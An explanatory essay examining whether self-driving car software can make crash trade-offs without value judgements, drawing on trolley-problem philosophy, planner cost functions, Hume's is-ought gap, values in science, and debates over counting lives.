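# Can a value-free algorithm settle moral trade-offs in self-driving car design?

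## The claim, and how a self-driving car decides

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver. Its makers write the software mainly to avoid collisions, but no software can avoid all of them. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives the ordinary example of a car stopped at a traffic light, hemmed in by other vehicles, with a distracted truck driver approaching from behind. The car cannot avoid an impact, however good its sensors are, and can at most make it less severe. In other crashes, the available manoeuvres endanger different people, so lowering the risk to some raises it for others. This is a moral trade-off, and the car's software needs some way of making it.

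In 2018, Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger argued in *How Self-Driving Car Policy Will Determine Life, Death and Everything In-Between* that no method could make such choices in a value-free way, meaning from facts and logic alone, with no judgement about what matters or who should bear harm. Frischmann is a professor of law, business and economics at Villanova University, and Selinger is a professor of philosophy at Rochester Institute of Technology. They were writing for the technology site Motherboard, shortly after a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

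### The propane tanks

Their example puts the reader in a self-driving car behind a truck. The truck sheds its load of large propane tanks, which fly towards the car. The passenger has no time to think through the possible responses, but the software can run through a great many of them. Frischmann and Selinger list seven things the car might do:

1. Stay in its lane and absorb the damage, so that the passenger probably dies.
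2. Swerve left into another car and kill its passengers, who, according to their data profiles, have several small children.
3. Swerve right into a different car and kill the one person in it, whose data profile shows a scientist close to finding a cure for cancer.
4. Save whichever people have paid most into a new kind of insurance against rare but inevitable accidents.
5. Save the passenger, and toss a simulated coin to decide between left and right.
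6. Give the passenger no priority, and pick at random among staying, swerving left and swerving right.
7. Do whatever best fits the owner's own values, which the car has on file from a morality test that the owner took when buying it.

The car can physically go only straight, left or right. The insurance payments, the coin, the wider lottery and the owner's test answers are rules for picking one of those three.

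Frischmann and Selinger conclude that there's "no value-free way to determine what the autonomous car should do." They add that nobody should see the choice among the seven as a computational problem that big data, sophisticated algorithms, machine learning or any other form of artificial intelligence can "solve". Such tools "can help evaluate and execute options", but in the end some human beings "must choose and have their values baked into the software". So Frischmann and Selinger can accept that a computer will predict the results of each swerve, and carry it out, better than any person could. Their claim is about the step in between, deciding which swerve is right.

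Frischmann and Selinger also anticipate the reply that a sufficiently advanced system will work out moral trade-offs for itself. They accept that artificial intelligence can produce decisions that nobody programmed or can explain. But they argue that when people become passengers, the decisions pass from drivers to designers and programmers, and society still has to settle who directs the designers. They call this the fundamental political question. Their candidates are politicians, the market, insurance companies, car executives, technologists, and car buyers, who might adjust their own "moral dashboard".

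Frischmann and Selinger also apply the claim to nonfatal accidents, including those in which someone loses a limb, is disabled for two years, or is left too shaken to ride in a car, and those that only wreck a vehicle and cause delay. In each case, a system that can choose among outcomes is distributing losses among people. They separate this question of priority from the legal question of who was at fault.

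Frischmann and Selinger then turn from accidents to everyday traffic. Suppose bad weather disrupts a city and software manages the traffic. It could minimise congestion or the social cost of congestion, which might mean holding some people on a jammed road so that others arrive sooner. Roads today mostly run on first come, first served, with exceptions for police cars, ambulances and buses. Software with everyone's destination could rank a woman going to a business meeting above a woman going to her son's music recital, or the other way round. It could sell priority. If only one of the two women could arrive on time, it could instruct the other to stay at home. Frischmann and Selinger think these everyday allocations weaken the argument, made by some people, that cases like the propane tanks are rare enough to leave for later. They find that argument reasonable for fatal dilemmas alone, but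 much less so when everyday allocations are included, because values become entrenched as engineers build them into the technology.

### From the trolley to the car

Frischmann and Selinger trace their case to the trolley problem, which they describe as a single choice about whether to pull a lever that diverts a trolley, saving five people and killing one. Philosophers usually use the name for the slightly different puzzle of why it seems permissible to kill one person to save five in some cases but not in others. Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem*, an essay collection he edited, that this puzzle arises from comparing two examples in which the harms are the same but most people's verdicts differ.

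The British philosopher Philippa Foot supplied the first such pair in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The paper examines a doctrine, which Catholics used in arguing about abortion, that a person may sometimes bring about a foreseen harm that it would be wrong to aim at. In one case, rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who committed it and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Although both cases exchange one life for five, most people think the driver should steer towards the one man but are appalled at the judge. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than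 the duty to help them.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in 1976. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, varied the story to find out which details mattered. In one version, the driver has fainted and a passer-by stands next to a switch. If she does nothing, she lets five people die but kills nobody. Thomson thought it was still permissible for her to turn the trolley, which was a problem for Foot's explanation. In another version, a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man who has refused to give his organs. In a third, the side track loops back towards the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because the body of the man on the loop stops it. In a fourth, an onlooker could push a very large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Everyone Thomson asked said that the driver may turn the trolley, but that the surgeon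 may not operate and the onlooker may not push.

These cases entered the literature on self-driving cars in the early 2010s. Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should best crash. He borrowed a 2012 case from the writer Gary Marcus in which a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, asked what a car should do if it must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old grandmother.

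Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, added the tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in a self-driving car on a mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs out, trips, and lies in the middle of the lane, blocking the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. Unlike in Foot's tram case, one person dies either way, so counting deaths cannot settle the choice, and one of the possible victims is the car's passenger. Millar wanted readers to ask both how the car should react and who should decide that.

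### One decision, step by step

For more than two decades, the dominant design for self-driving software was a chain of separate modules, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Cameras, radar, laser range-finders, wheel sensors and satellite positioning collect raw data, which the software combines with a map to work out where the car is. A perception module then identifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. In Goodall's bridge example, it would detect a bus coming fast across the centre line. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. On the bridge, it would give a high probability that the bus keeps coming and a low one that its driver corrects. The planner uses these forecasts to choose the car's path and speed, and a control module turns the chosen path into commands to the steering,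 throttle and brakes.

The moral trade-off, if there is one, falls to the planner. Typically it compares possible paths by means of a cost function, a formula that gives each path a score, and the lowest score wins. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the usual ingredients as distance, passenger comfort, safety, energy use and the risk of collision. On an ordinary day these produce a smooth and sensible drive. For a crash, Goodall proposes what he calls a primitive form of the function:

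$$f(X)=\sum_{x\in X} s(x)\,P(x\mid X)$$

Here *X* is the set of possible outcomes of one path, *s(x)* is the severity of one outcome, and *P(x|X)* is the probability of that outcome if the car takes that path. The planner multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability and adds the results to get the path's expected harm. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally, since someone has to express death, injury and property damage as comparable numbers.

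Goodall gives the car on the bridge three paths. It can veer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle. It can meet the bus head-on, for a moderate crash involving both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids any crash if the bus corrects its course and otherwise causes a severe one. He attaches no figures to these paths, so the ones below are illustrative, based on an assumed nine in ten chance that the bus does not correct its course.

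| Path | Harm to people in the car | Harm to people on the bus | Probability of that harm | Score, equal weights | Score, bus harm counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the bridge | 7 | 0 | 1.0 | 7 | 7 |
| Head-on | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 6 | 8 |
| Squeeze past | 7 | 3 | 0.9 | 9 | 11.7 |

The last column shows the effect of a weight, the number in a cost function that sets how much one kind of harm, or harm to one party, counts relative to another. With equal weights, the head-on path has the lowest score, but if harm to the people on the bus has a weight of two, the car goes off the bridge.

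Weights are routine in engineering, and most of them have nothing to do with crashes. A heavier weight on steering changes, for instance, gives a gentler ride that strays a little further from the intended line. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner in which each term of the cost function has a whole-number weight from 0 to 10, and a language model resets the weights to suit the situation or a user's request. The model's instructions are to explain the change in simple words, without mentioning weights, parameters or cost.

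Some requirements are hard to express in a score. A designer who wants the car never to hit a pedestrian for the sake of a smoother ride can make this a constraint, a condition that a path must meet whatever its score. The planner then discards every path that breaks the constraint and scores only the rest. Designers can treat a solid centre line the same way. But sometimes no path meets every constraint, as when the car can avoid a collision only by crossing that line. The software must still choose a path, so designers commonly replace constraints with very large penalties in the score, and the planner then breaks a constraint only when it has to. If several constraints conflict, the sizes of their penalties determine which one it breaks.

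Newer systems separate the modules less clearly. In end-to-end driving, engineers train all the parts of a neural network together to turn sensor data into driving commands. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's 2024 software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one such network. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that many end-to-end designs keep considerable internal structure. Some still score paths. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate a cost for each path the car could physically follow, so the costs come from data and engineers can still inspect them.

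This report often refers to two families of moral theory, utilitarian and deontological. Utilitarians judge an option by the total good and harm it produces. On the bridge, a utilitarian would choose the path with the fewest expected injuries, no matter who suffers them. Deontologists judge an option by duties and rights, which can forbid an act even when it would reduce total harm. A deontologist might hold, for example, that the car may not swerve into a bystander who was in no danger, even to spare several people ahead. Goodall remarks that engineers take readily to both kinds of theory because computers are good at maximising functions and following rules. A cost function loosely resembles utilitarian reasoning, and a constraint loosely resembles a deontological rule. But a cost function that counts the car's own passengers double, for instance, is not utilitarian.

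Whatever the design, people make the important choices long before the crash. A human driver on the bridge would have a moment to react, under great stress, with a narrow field of view and little experience of handling a car at its limits. The automated car reacts to the same bus by running logic that a programmer defined "ahead of time", in Goodall's words, perhaps months or years earlier. In a learned system, the early choices include which driving data to train on and which outcomes to reward. Handing control back to the person in the seat is rarely a solution. Goodall cites American road-design guidance that allows drivers 200 to 400 metres to take in an unusual situation and respond at 100 kilometres an hour, or roughly 7 to 14 seconds of travel. A passenger who has stopped watching the road may get only two or three seconds. The designer has time to deliberate and consult other people,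 and the result goes into every car that runs the software.

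## Why the same facts can support different choices

Frischmann and Selinger run three different claims together:

- Every algorithm that makes a moral trade-off embodies values.
- No computation can discover which values are right.
- People must therefore choose the values.

A person can consistently accept some of these claims and reject others. If a computer one day worked out the correct values and engineers installed them in a car, the car's software would embody values that a computation had discovered. If no computer could ever discover the right values, it still wouldn't follow that every program contains values, since a program that sorts names into alphabetical order doesn't. The claim about people also needs more support than its "therefore" suggests, because software can embody values that nobody deliberately chose. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* points out that even if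 programmers never plan for an unavoidable crash, the car's general driving controls will determine how it reacts to one.

### One crash, three rules

Suppose a car is about to crash and everyone agrees on the risks. If it stays in its lane, its one occupant has a 0.8 chance of dying and nobody else is in danger. If it swerves left, the occupant is safe, but two people there each have a 0.5 chance of dying. If it swerves right, the occupant is safe, but one person there has a 0.6 chance of dying. No other harm is at stake, and the software has no information about who these people are.

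| Path | Risk of death | Expected deaths | Highest risk to any one person | Redirects the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Occupant, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| Left | Two people, 0.5 each | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Right | One person, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |

A designer who wants the fewest expected deaths will send the car right. A designer who follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best, will send it left, where nobody's risk is above 0.5. A third designer, who thinks a car should not redirect harm onto people who were in no danger, will keep it in its lane. There are serious arguments for and against each rule, but they aren't about the figures in the table, so the designers could still disagree even if they all had the best sensors.

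Once a designer has a rule, the facts can change the choice. If the risk to the person on the right were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the designer who counts expected deaths would switch from right to stay. The rule also determines which facts a designer needs. Suppose a fourth designer wants to minimise the chance that anyone dies. She has to know whether the two people on the left would live or die independently. If so, the chance of at least one death there is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.75, and she would send the car right. If they are sitting together and would either both live or both die, the chance is only 0.5, and she would send it left. The designer who counts expected deaths doesn't need to know this, because the expected total on the left is 1.0 either way.

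Designers also have some choice over whether to consider crashes one at a time or together. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) argues that this can change which choice is right when there is risk. Someone looking at this one crash sees a gamble with particular people's lives. A regulator looking at 10,000 independent crashes of the same kind can be almost certain that about 8,000 people will die if cars always stay, 10,000 if they always go left and 6,000 if they always go right. The totals make the case for going right look stronger, although the risks in each crash are the same.

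The behaviour of working planners also depends on the rule, in ordinary traffic as well as in crashes. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues tested one planner with three cost functions. The "egoistic" function counted only the risk to the car, the "altruistic" one counted only the risk to other road users, and the "collective" one averaged the two. At a simulated T-junction with the same traffic each time, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle reached the junction, while the altruistic and collective cars stopped and let a vehicle pass first. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) states that all planners distribute risk among road users, at least implicitly, and that manufacturers have an incentive to favour their own passengers.

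One way to test whether a program contains a value judgement is to imagine two competent designers who agree on all the facts but hold different values. If they would have good reason to write the program differently, it contains one. Sorting names is value-free by this test. So is a program that works out the table above and prints "for the fewest expected deaths, go right; to protect whoever is most at risk, go left; to avoid redirecting harm, stay". A utilitarian and a deontologist could write that program together without disagreeing. But software that steers the car has to act on one of these rules, and the two designers would want different ones.

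### From "is" to "ought"

The designer who sends the car right could set out her reasoning like this:

1. Going right leads to the fewest expected deaths.
2. The car ought to take the path with the fewest expected deaths.
3. So the car ought to go right.

Only the first step is a matter of measurement and prediction, and the conclusion doesn't follow without the second. The Scottish philosopher David Hume described this gap in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* published in 1740. He noticed that writers on morality would make statements about what is and is not, then suddenly switch to what ought to be. He asked them to explain how this new relation could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it."

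Hume's remark became the rule that no "ought" follows from an "is", but as it stands the rule has counterexamples. The logician Arthur Prior published several in 1960, and Pigden (2025) sets out one of them in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of the same name. Suppose the English commonly drink tea. It follows logically that either the English commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot, or both. If that either-or sentence is a moral one, then a moral conclusion has followed from a plain fact. If it isn't, then combine it with another non-moral premise, that the English *don't* commonly drink tea. Together they entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral conclusion.

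Russell repairs the rule in her book and proves the repaired version. Roughly, she treats premises as descriptive if their truth doesn't depend on which possible states of the world are ideal, and a sentence as normative if its truth can depend on that. Descriptive premises then never entail a normative sentence unless they make it true no matter what is ideal. The first tea argument falls under this exception, because the fact about tea makes the either-or sentence true whatever ought to happen to New Zealanders. The second isn't a counterexample because its premises, taken together, aren't purely descriptive. Neither kind of argument would help in choosing a car's path, which requires a conclusion that favours one path over the others.

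Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, considers the rule false because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". But in a moral trade-off the car can take several paths, so none of them is necessary, and this exception doesn't apply either. So no value-free program can derive the conclusion that the car ought to go right, left or straight on.

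### The cost of being wrong

So far the figures 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 have been taken as given. A second argument, from the philosophy of science, is that accepting figures like these already involves value judgements. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compares two hypotheses, that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would rightly demand much better evidence about the drug. Choosing a significance level in statistics involves the same judgement. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a one-in-twenty risk of rejecting a true hypothesis, and nothing in the data requires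 that figure rather than 1 per cent. A similar judgement is needed whenever driving software has to treat an uncertain shape as a pedestrian or as nothing.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus, which a doctor may want to give to children and a vet to pet monkeys. The probability that the batch is safe is the same for both, but it might be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children. A single verdict that the batch is safe can't account for both uses, but reporting the probability lets the doctor and the vet each weigh the stakes.

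Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and so still has to make the judgement about error, one step earlier. Jeffrey answered that the scientist needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that those difficulties might be fatal to it.

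Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, takes Rudner's side and argues that values affect even the raw data. In a 1978 study, researchers fed rats three different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the same slides and disagreed about how much cancer they showed. Reading a doubtful slide as healthy risks making dioxin look safer than it is, which leads to weak regulation, while reading it as cancerous risks needlessly strict regulation, and nothing on the slide shows which mistake is worse. In Douglas's view, attaching error estimates to the data doesn't remove the need for judgement, because scientists then have to decide whether the estimates are reliable enough.

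The dispute continues, and not everyone who defends Rudner's conclusion defends his argument. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault the argument, but argues on revised grounds that scientists who advise policy makers can't avoid value judgements. Wavell thinks Rudner's argument works where people use a hypothesis for social or medical purposes and fails where they only want to advance knowledge. A car's software clearly has a practical purpose, so on Wavell's view the argument would apply to it.

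Much of this disagreement doesn't matter for the car. Jeffrey's solution separates the person who estimates the probability from the person who acts on it, but a self-driving car does both jobs. Jeffrey observed that someone who trusts the ice on a lake can't arrange to fall in only part way. Similarly, a car that is 60 per cent confident in a manoeuvre can't perform 60 per cent of it. If Jeffrey is right, the perception and prediction software could in principle supply value-free probabilities, but the planner would still need values to act on them. If Rudner and Douglas are right, the probabilities contain value judgements too.

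Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, extends the argument to machine learning. Any finite set of data is compatible with many different conclusions, so a program that learns from data needs assumptions that the data don't supply. Johnson considers a fallback position like Jeffrey's, that only updating probabilities from a fixed body of evidence is value-free. She doubts that even this is value-free, and argues that a machine-learning program that did nothing else would have extremely limited uses.

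### When one path is safest for everyone

Not every driving decision involves a difficult value judgement. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Suppose the car in the example could also brake hard in its lane and stop without risk to anyone. Braking would then dominate the other three paths, and the designers who disagreed before would all choose it. They would still be making value judgements, but ones that hardly anyone disputes: that a lower risk of death is better than a higher one, that the comparison should include everyone affected, and that a little delay or a damaged tyre doesn't outweigh a life.

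The result changes if braking lowers the occupant's risk only to 0.3. Braking still dominates staying in the lane without braking, so the planner can discard that path. But it doesn't dominate swerving, which would reduce the occupant's risk to zero by putting someone else at risk. All three rules in the example would still have the car brake, because braking has the fewest expected deaths and the lowest risk for the worst-off person, and it redirects no harm. However, a designer who puts the occupant's safety before everyone else's would have the car swerve. Agreement among several rules can therefore make a choice easy to defend without making it value-free.

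Pareto dominance therefore limits Frischmann and Selinger's claim. A planner can remove every dominated path with almost no controversy, and in most driving this may leave only one sensible path. But removing dominated paths can't settle a moral trade-off, in which no path is safest for everyone.

Some changes that seem to benefit everyone leave someone worse off. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran their planner through 683 simulated scenarios. Compared with the egoistic cost function, the collective one reduced the risk to every other road user by between 8.4 and 22.3 per cent and raised the risk to the car by between 7.5 and 8.7 per cent. Many people would consider that a good trade-off, but somebody has to judge that the car's occupant ought to accept the extra risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues also find that the collective function does best at minimising overall risk, but they measure overall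 risk by the collective score itself, which gives equal weight to the car's side and the other side of each possible collision. A manufacturer that gave its passengers more weight would measure overall risk differently and might find that another function did best. The other vehicles in the simulations didn't react to the car, so the percentages may not carry over to real traffic.

### Could a computer discover the right values?

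Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If it is a moral fact that a car ought to minimise expected deaths, then going right in the example is correct and going left is a mistake. This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks that values in software are merely somebody's preferences. But the software still isn't value-free, because it contains the premise that fewer expected deaths are better, and the realist only adds that this premise is true.

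Hume's gap is no obstacle to moral realism. Pigden explains why by comparing it with other gaps that Russell treats in the same proof. No set of statements about the past entails a substantive statement about the future, and no set of statements about particular things entails a general law, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about the future or no true general laws. Just before the passage about "ought", Hume also argued that vice isn't a matter of fact in the object. If you examine a wilful murder, he wrote, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but not the vice, until you look into your own breast and discover a feeling of disapproval. This is a separate argument, and one can reject it while accepting his point about deduction.

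Many realists also hold that the ordinary facts of a situation fix the moral facts, so two crashes identical in every physical respect can't differ in what the car ought to do. Even if they're right, a computer with all the physical facts would need a further premise connecting them to the moral facts before it could calculate what the car ought to do. As Pigden points out, that connection, if there is one, isn't a truth of logic.

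Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, gives the most direct argument that no computation can discover which values are right. She considers cars that use reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error according to a reward that engineers define. Such a system can learn to do the right thing in a crash only if somebody has already specified what "right" is. Unless one knows the answer beforehand, she writes, "the math cannot help." Researchers could instead survey people about moral dilemmas and train the software on the replies, but this would produce a model of what people think, which may differ from what morality requires.

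Roff's argument is convincing about systems that optimise towards a target, but it doesn't rule out a program that reasons about ethics roughly as people do, by testing principles against cases and revising both. If people can discover moral truths by reasoning, it's unclear why no machine could ever do so. If there are no moral truths, neither people nor machines can discover them. To show that values are beyond computation in particular, Frischmann and Selinger would have to find something in human moral reasoning that no computer could reproduce, and they don't try to. Their claim about discovery is much less secure than their claim that the software embodies values.

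A more practical difficulty is that people have no agreed way to recognise the right answer if a machine produced it. Philosophers haven't settled on one moral code in over 2,000 years, as Roff notes, and they don't agree about the trolley problem either. Rudner thought values could be studied rigorously, and he ended his paper by calling for "a science of ethics", which he expected to take many generations even to launch properly. Until something like it exists, anyone who installs a machine's moral conclusions in a car is relying on their own judgement that the machine got them right. A columnist in Prospect's *Driverless cars* (2018) insists that there is no algorithm for ethics but accepts that society will have to write ethical algorithms anyway, as imperfect substitutes for human judgement.

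### Value-laden but not arbitrary

A program that contains values can still be objective, and one set of values can still be better than another. Douglas identifies seven meanings of "objective" other than "value-free", and several of them apply to a car. One is that people don't let their values take the place of evidence. A designer may decide that the car should minimise expected deaths, but he must not lower the 0.6 to 0.4 just because he wants the car to go right. Another is that a procedure gives the same result whoever carries it out, as a planner will if engineers run the same version on the same inputs. A third is that a suitably varied group of people reaches agreement through critical discussion, although Douglas concedes that nobody has fully worked out who should be in the group or what counts as agreement.

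Douglas also does not think that every value deserves consideration. A middle position can be a reasonable basis for a decision while a debate is still open, but she excludes racist and sexist values from any such balancing because there are good moral reasons for having rejected them. A planner that gave less weight to pedestrians of one race would be indefensible, and the fact that all planners contain values would not excuse it.

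These standards rule out many bad designs, but they don't determine which of the three rules in the example to choose. A careful and honest designer could adopt any of them, publish her reasons and apply the rule consistently. People can then ask her whether she would accept the rule if she were the person on the right, or whether it has absurd results in other cases, and she may change her mind. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make, and doing this in driving software would at least let people start asking such questions.

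### From values in the software to people choosing them

If every planner that makes moral trade-offs embodies values, something has to determine which ones, but nobody has to choose them deliberately. An engineer might adjust a cost function until test passengers find the ride safe and comfortable, and so give the occupants priority over cyclists without having considered whether they should have it. People would have given the car these values, but it would be odd to say that they chose them.

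"People must choose" is therefore better understood as a claim about what ought to happen. Frischmann and Selinger clearly mean it this way, since they reject "I'm just an engineer" as a response to ethical questions. Their moral reason is that when a system allocates life and death, somebody should decide openly how it does so. Most people would probably agree, but this is a further value judgement, which neither Hume's gap nor the consequences of error establish. It also doesn't depend on computers being unable to discover the right values. Even if a computer could, people might reasonably insist on examining its answer and being able to reject it.

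The argument also doesn't settle which people should choose. In *Algorithms and value judgements*, Peterson counts even the machine itself among the common answers, and proposes that the judgement belongs to whoever should make it in the most morally similar case without an algorithm. For medical software, that case might be a doctor making the same diagnosis unaided. A similar case is harder to find for a crash, because the nearest one is a human driver, who usually doesn't make a considered choice.

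## Saving one or many: fewest deaths, the worst-off first, or a lottery

A planner could minimise the number of deaths, protect whoever would fare worst, or pick a path at random. All three rules can look neutral because none requires anyone to judge who the people are. They use facts that a car could in principle estimate, such as how many people are on each path and how likely each is to survive. Philosophers have argued about these rules for decades, mostly in rescue cases that don't involve cars.

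### Do the numbers count?

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejects the view, obvious to most people, that one should save five people rather than one, other things being equal. He borrows a case from Foot in which six people will die without a drug. One of them needs the owner's whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. If the owner has no special tie to any of the six, Taurek would have her toss a coin, so that everyone has a 50 per cent chance of living. He would do the same with fifty people against one.

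Taurek's argument starts with the one person, whom he calls David. If the drug belongs to David, Taurek thinks David may take it, and that the five could not persuade him to give it up by telling him that their deaths would be worse than his. David could ask, "Worse for whom?" His death would be worse for him, and each of the other deaths would be worse for the person who died, but nobody would suffer five deaths. Taurek then argues that if David may put his own life first, another owner of the drug may take David's side, and so has no duty to save the five merely because there are more of them.

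Taurek would add up the value of objects. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would rescue the five in one room before the one in another. But he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses, and nobody's loss grows because four other people die too. He thinks the same about pain, since many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had made a similar point in 1967 in *Who is Wronged?*, a short reply to Foot. She argued that if the owner gives the drug to the one person, none of the five can complain that the owner wronged him. Anscombe's claim is narrower than Taurek's because it concerns only what the owner owes each person. Course notes from the University of Pittsburgh distinguish justice from charity, and describe Taurek's conclusion as being about charity, or benevolence, alone.

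Most people think David may save himself because the life at stake is his own. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) argues that this permission doesn't extend to a stranger who would lose nothing either way. Suppose you can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without losing anything yourself. The second stranger might be entitled to save his own arm rather than the first one's life. If his permission extended to you, you could let a man die to save somebody else's arm. Taurek accepts this, but Parfit expects that few others will. The objection matters for cars because their designers are usually third parties. People might forgive a passenger who grabbed the wheel to save himself, but it doesn't follow that engineers may write software that does it for him.

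Parfit also sees nothing mysterious in adding up harms to different people. A person who has fifty headaches suffers more than if he had one. If fifty people have one similar headache each, they suffer about as much in total as the person who has fifty, although no single person feels all of it. Parfit writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," and so rejects the charge that saving the larger group shows unequal concern.

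The American philosopher Frances Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), offers an argument that more deaths are worse which doesn't begin by adding losses together. With names supplied, it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is worse if Ben and Carol both die than if only Ben dies, because it is worse for Carol and no better for Ben.
2. If only one person dies, it is equally bad whether that person is Ben or Ann.
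3. So it is worse if Ben and Carol both die than if only Ann dies.

Taurek would presumably reject the second step, since Ben's death is much worse for Ben. Kamm therefore needs an impersonal point of view, from which one outcome can be better or worse than another without being so for anyone in particular. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), she leads up to it by imagining two men whose headaches alternate, with Joe's going away whenever Jim's starts. Each change is worse for one man and better for the other, but it seems possible to judge that things overall are neither better nor worse.

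Kamm and another American philosopher, T. M. Scanlon, also argue that each extra person must make a difference. If a rescuer can save either of two people, their claims balance, so it would be fair to toss a coin. If a second person joins one side and she still tosses the coin, she does exactly what she would have done without him. He can object that his life had no effect on her decision, although everybody agrees that it matters as much as the other two. To give his life any weight, she has to let it break the tie. As Leben (2019) describes Scanlon's complaint in *Ethics for Robots*, a rescuer who merely lumps this person in with the others unfairly discounts his life.

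A defender of Taurek could reply that the rescuer doesn't ignore the newcomer, because he gives him the same 50 per cent chance as everyone else. The tie-break also seems to work only if the rescuer considers the two people on one side together, which Taurek refuses to do. Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, argues instead that refusing to count leads to inconsistent choices.

Together, these replies give a designer good reasons to count lives. Parfit could think of nobody except the writer C. S. Lewis who shared the view that harming any number of people is no worse than harming just one of them as badly. But the reasons these replies give are all moral. Even if a camera helps establish that there are five people on the left and one on the right, the designer still needs a moral argument to conclude that five separate losses make a greater loss.

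Someone also has to decide what to leave out of the count. Taurek observes that people who would save the greater number usually add "other things being equal", partly to allow for exceptions, such as someone about to discover a wonder drug. The scientist in Frischmann and Selinger's propane example is such a person. It may well be right for a planner to count her as one life and ignore her research, but that is still a decision by its designers that her research shouldn't matter.

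Taurek makes one concession that bears directly on cars. In his example, a volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a few at the south, and the only Coast Guard ship is halfway between them. Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to go north, because the islanders, who all have an equal claim on the ship, could have agreed beforehand to a policy of saving the larger group. If none of them knows where he will be when the volcano erupts, that policy gives each of them the best chance of being saved. Driving software is also a policy that people adopt before they know who will be in the crash. Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, similarly separates social policy from an individual's duties, though she doubts that the bare numbers are what matters in social policy.

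The agreement depends on people not knowing which group they'll be in. Taurek then imagines that the southerners live permanently in the south. They would pay as much for the ship as the northerners but get less protection from it, so they could reasonably hold out for a fairer policy or a lower price. Someone who always cycles alone might have a similar complaint about cars that minimise deaths, because she would be in the smaller group far more often than someone who commutes on a full bus. Traffic data could show how much worse she would do, but people would still have to judge whether that was unfair.

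### When saving more people means killing someone

The owner of the drug only decides whom to save, but a car that swerves may kill someone who would otherwise have been safe. Even a person who thinks the number of lives saved matters could object to that.

Foot calls the stricter duty not to injure people negative and the duty to help them positive. In the drug case only positive duties conflict, and she thought the owner should help the five. The tram driver's negative duties conflict, because he will kill either five people or one, and he should kill as few as he can. But the judge has a negative duty to the innocent man and only a positive duty to the hostages. So on her account the number of people affected can settle a conflict between duties of the same kind, but it doesn't generally justify killing one person to rescue several.

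In one possible crash, a self-driving car is heading for five pedestrians and can avoid them only by swerving into a sixth. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes another, in which a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a car with five passengers. The car can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. If staying on course would kill all five and swerving would kill only the one, a planner that minimises deaths will swerve in both cases.

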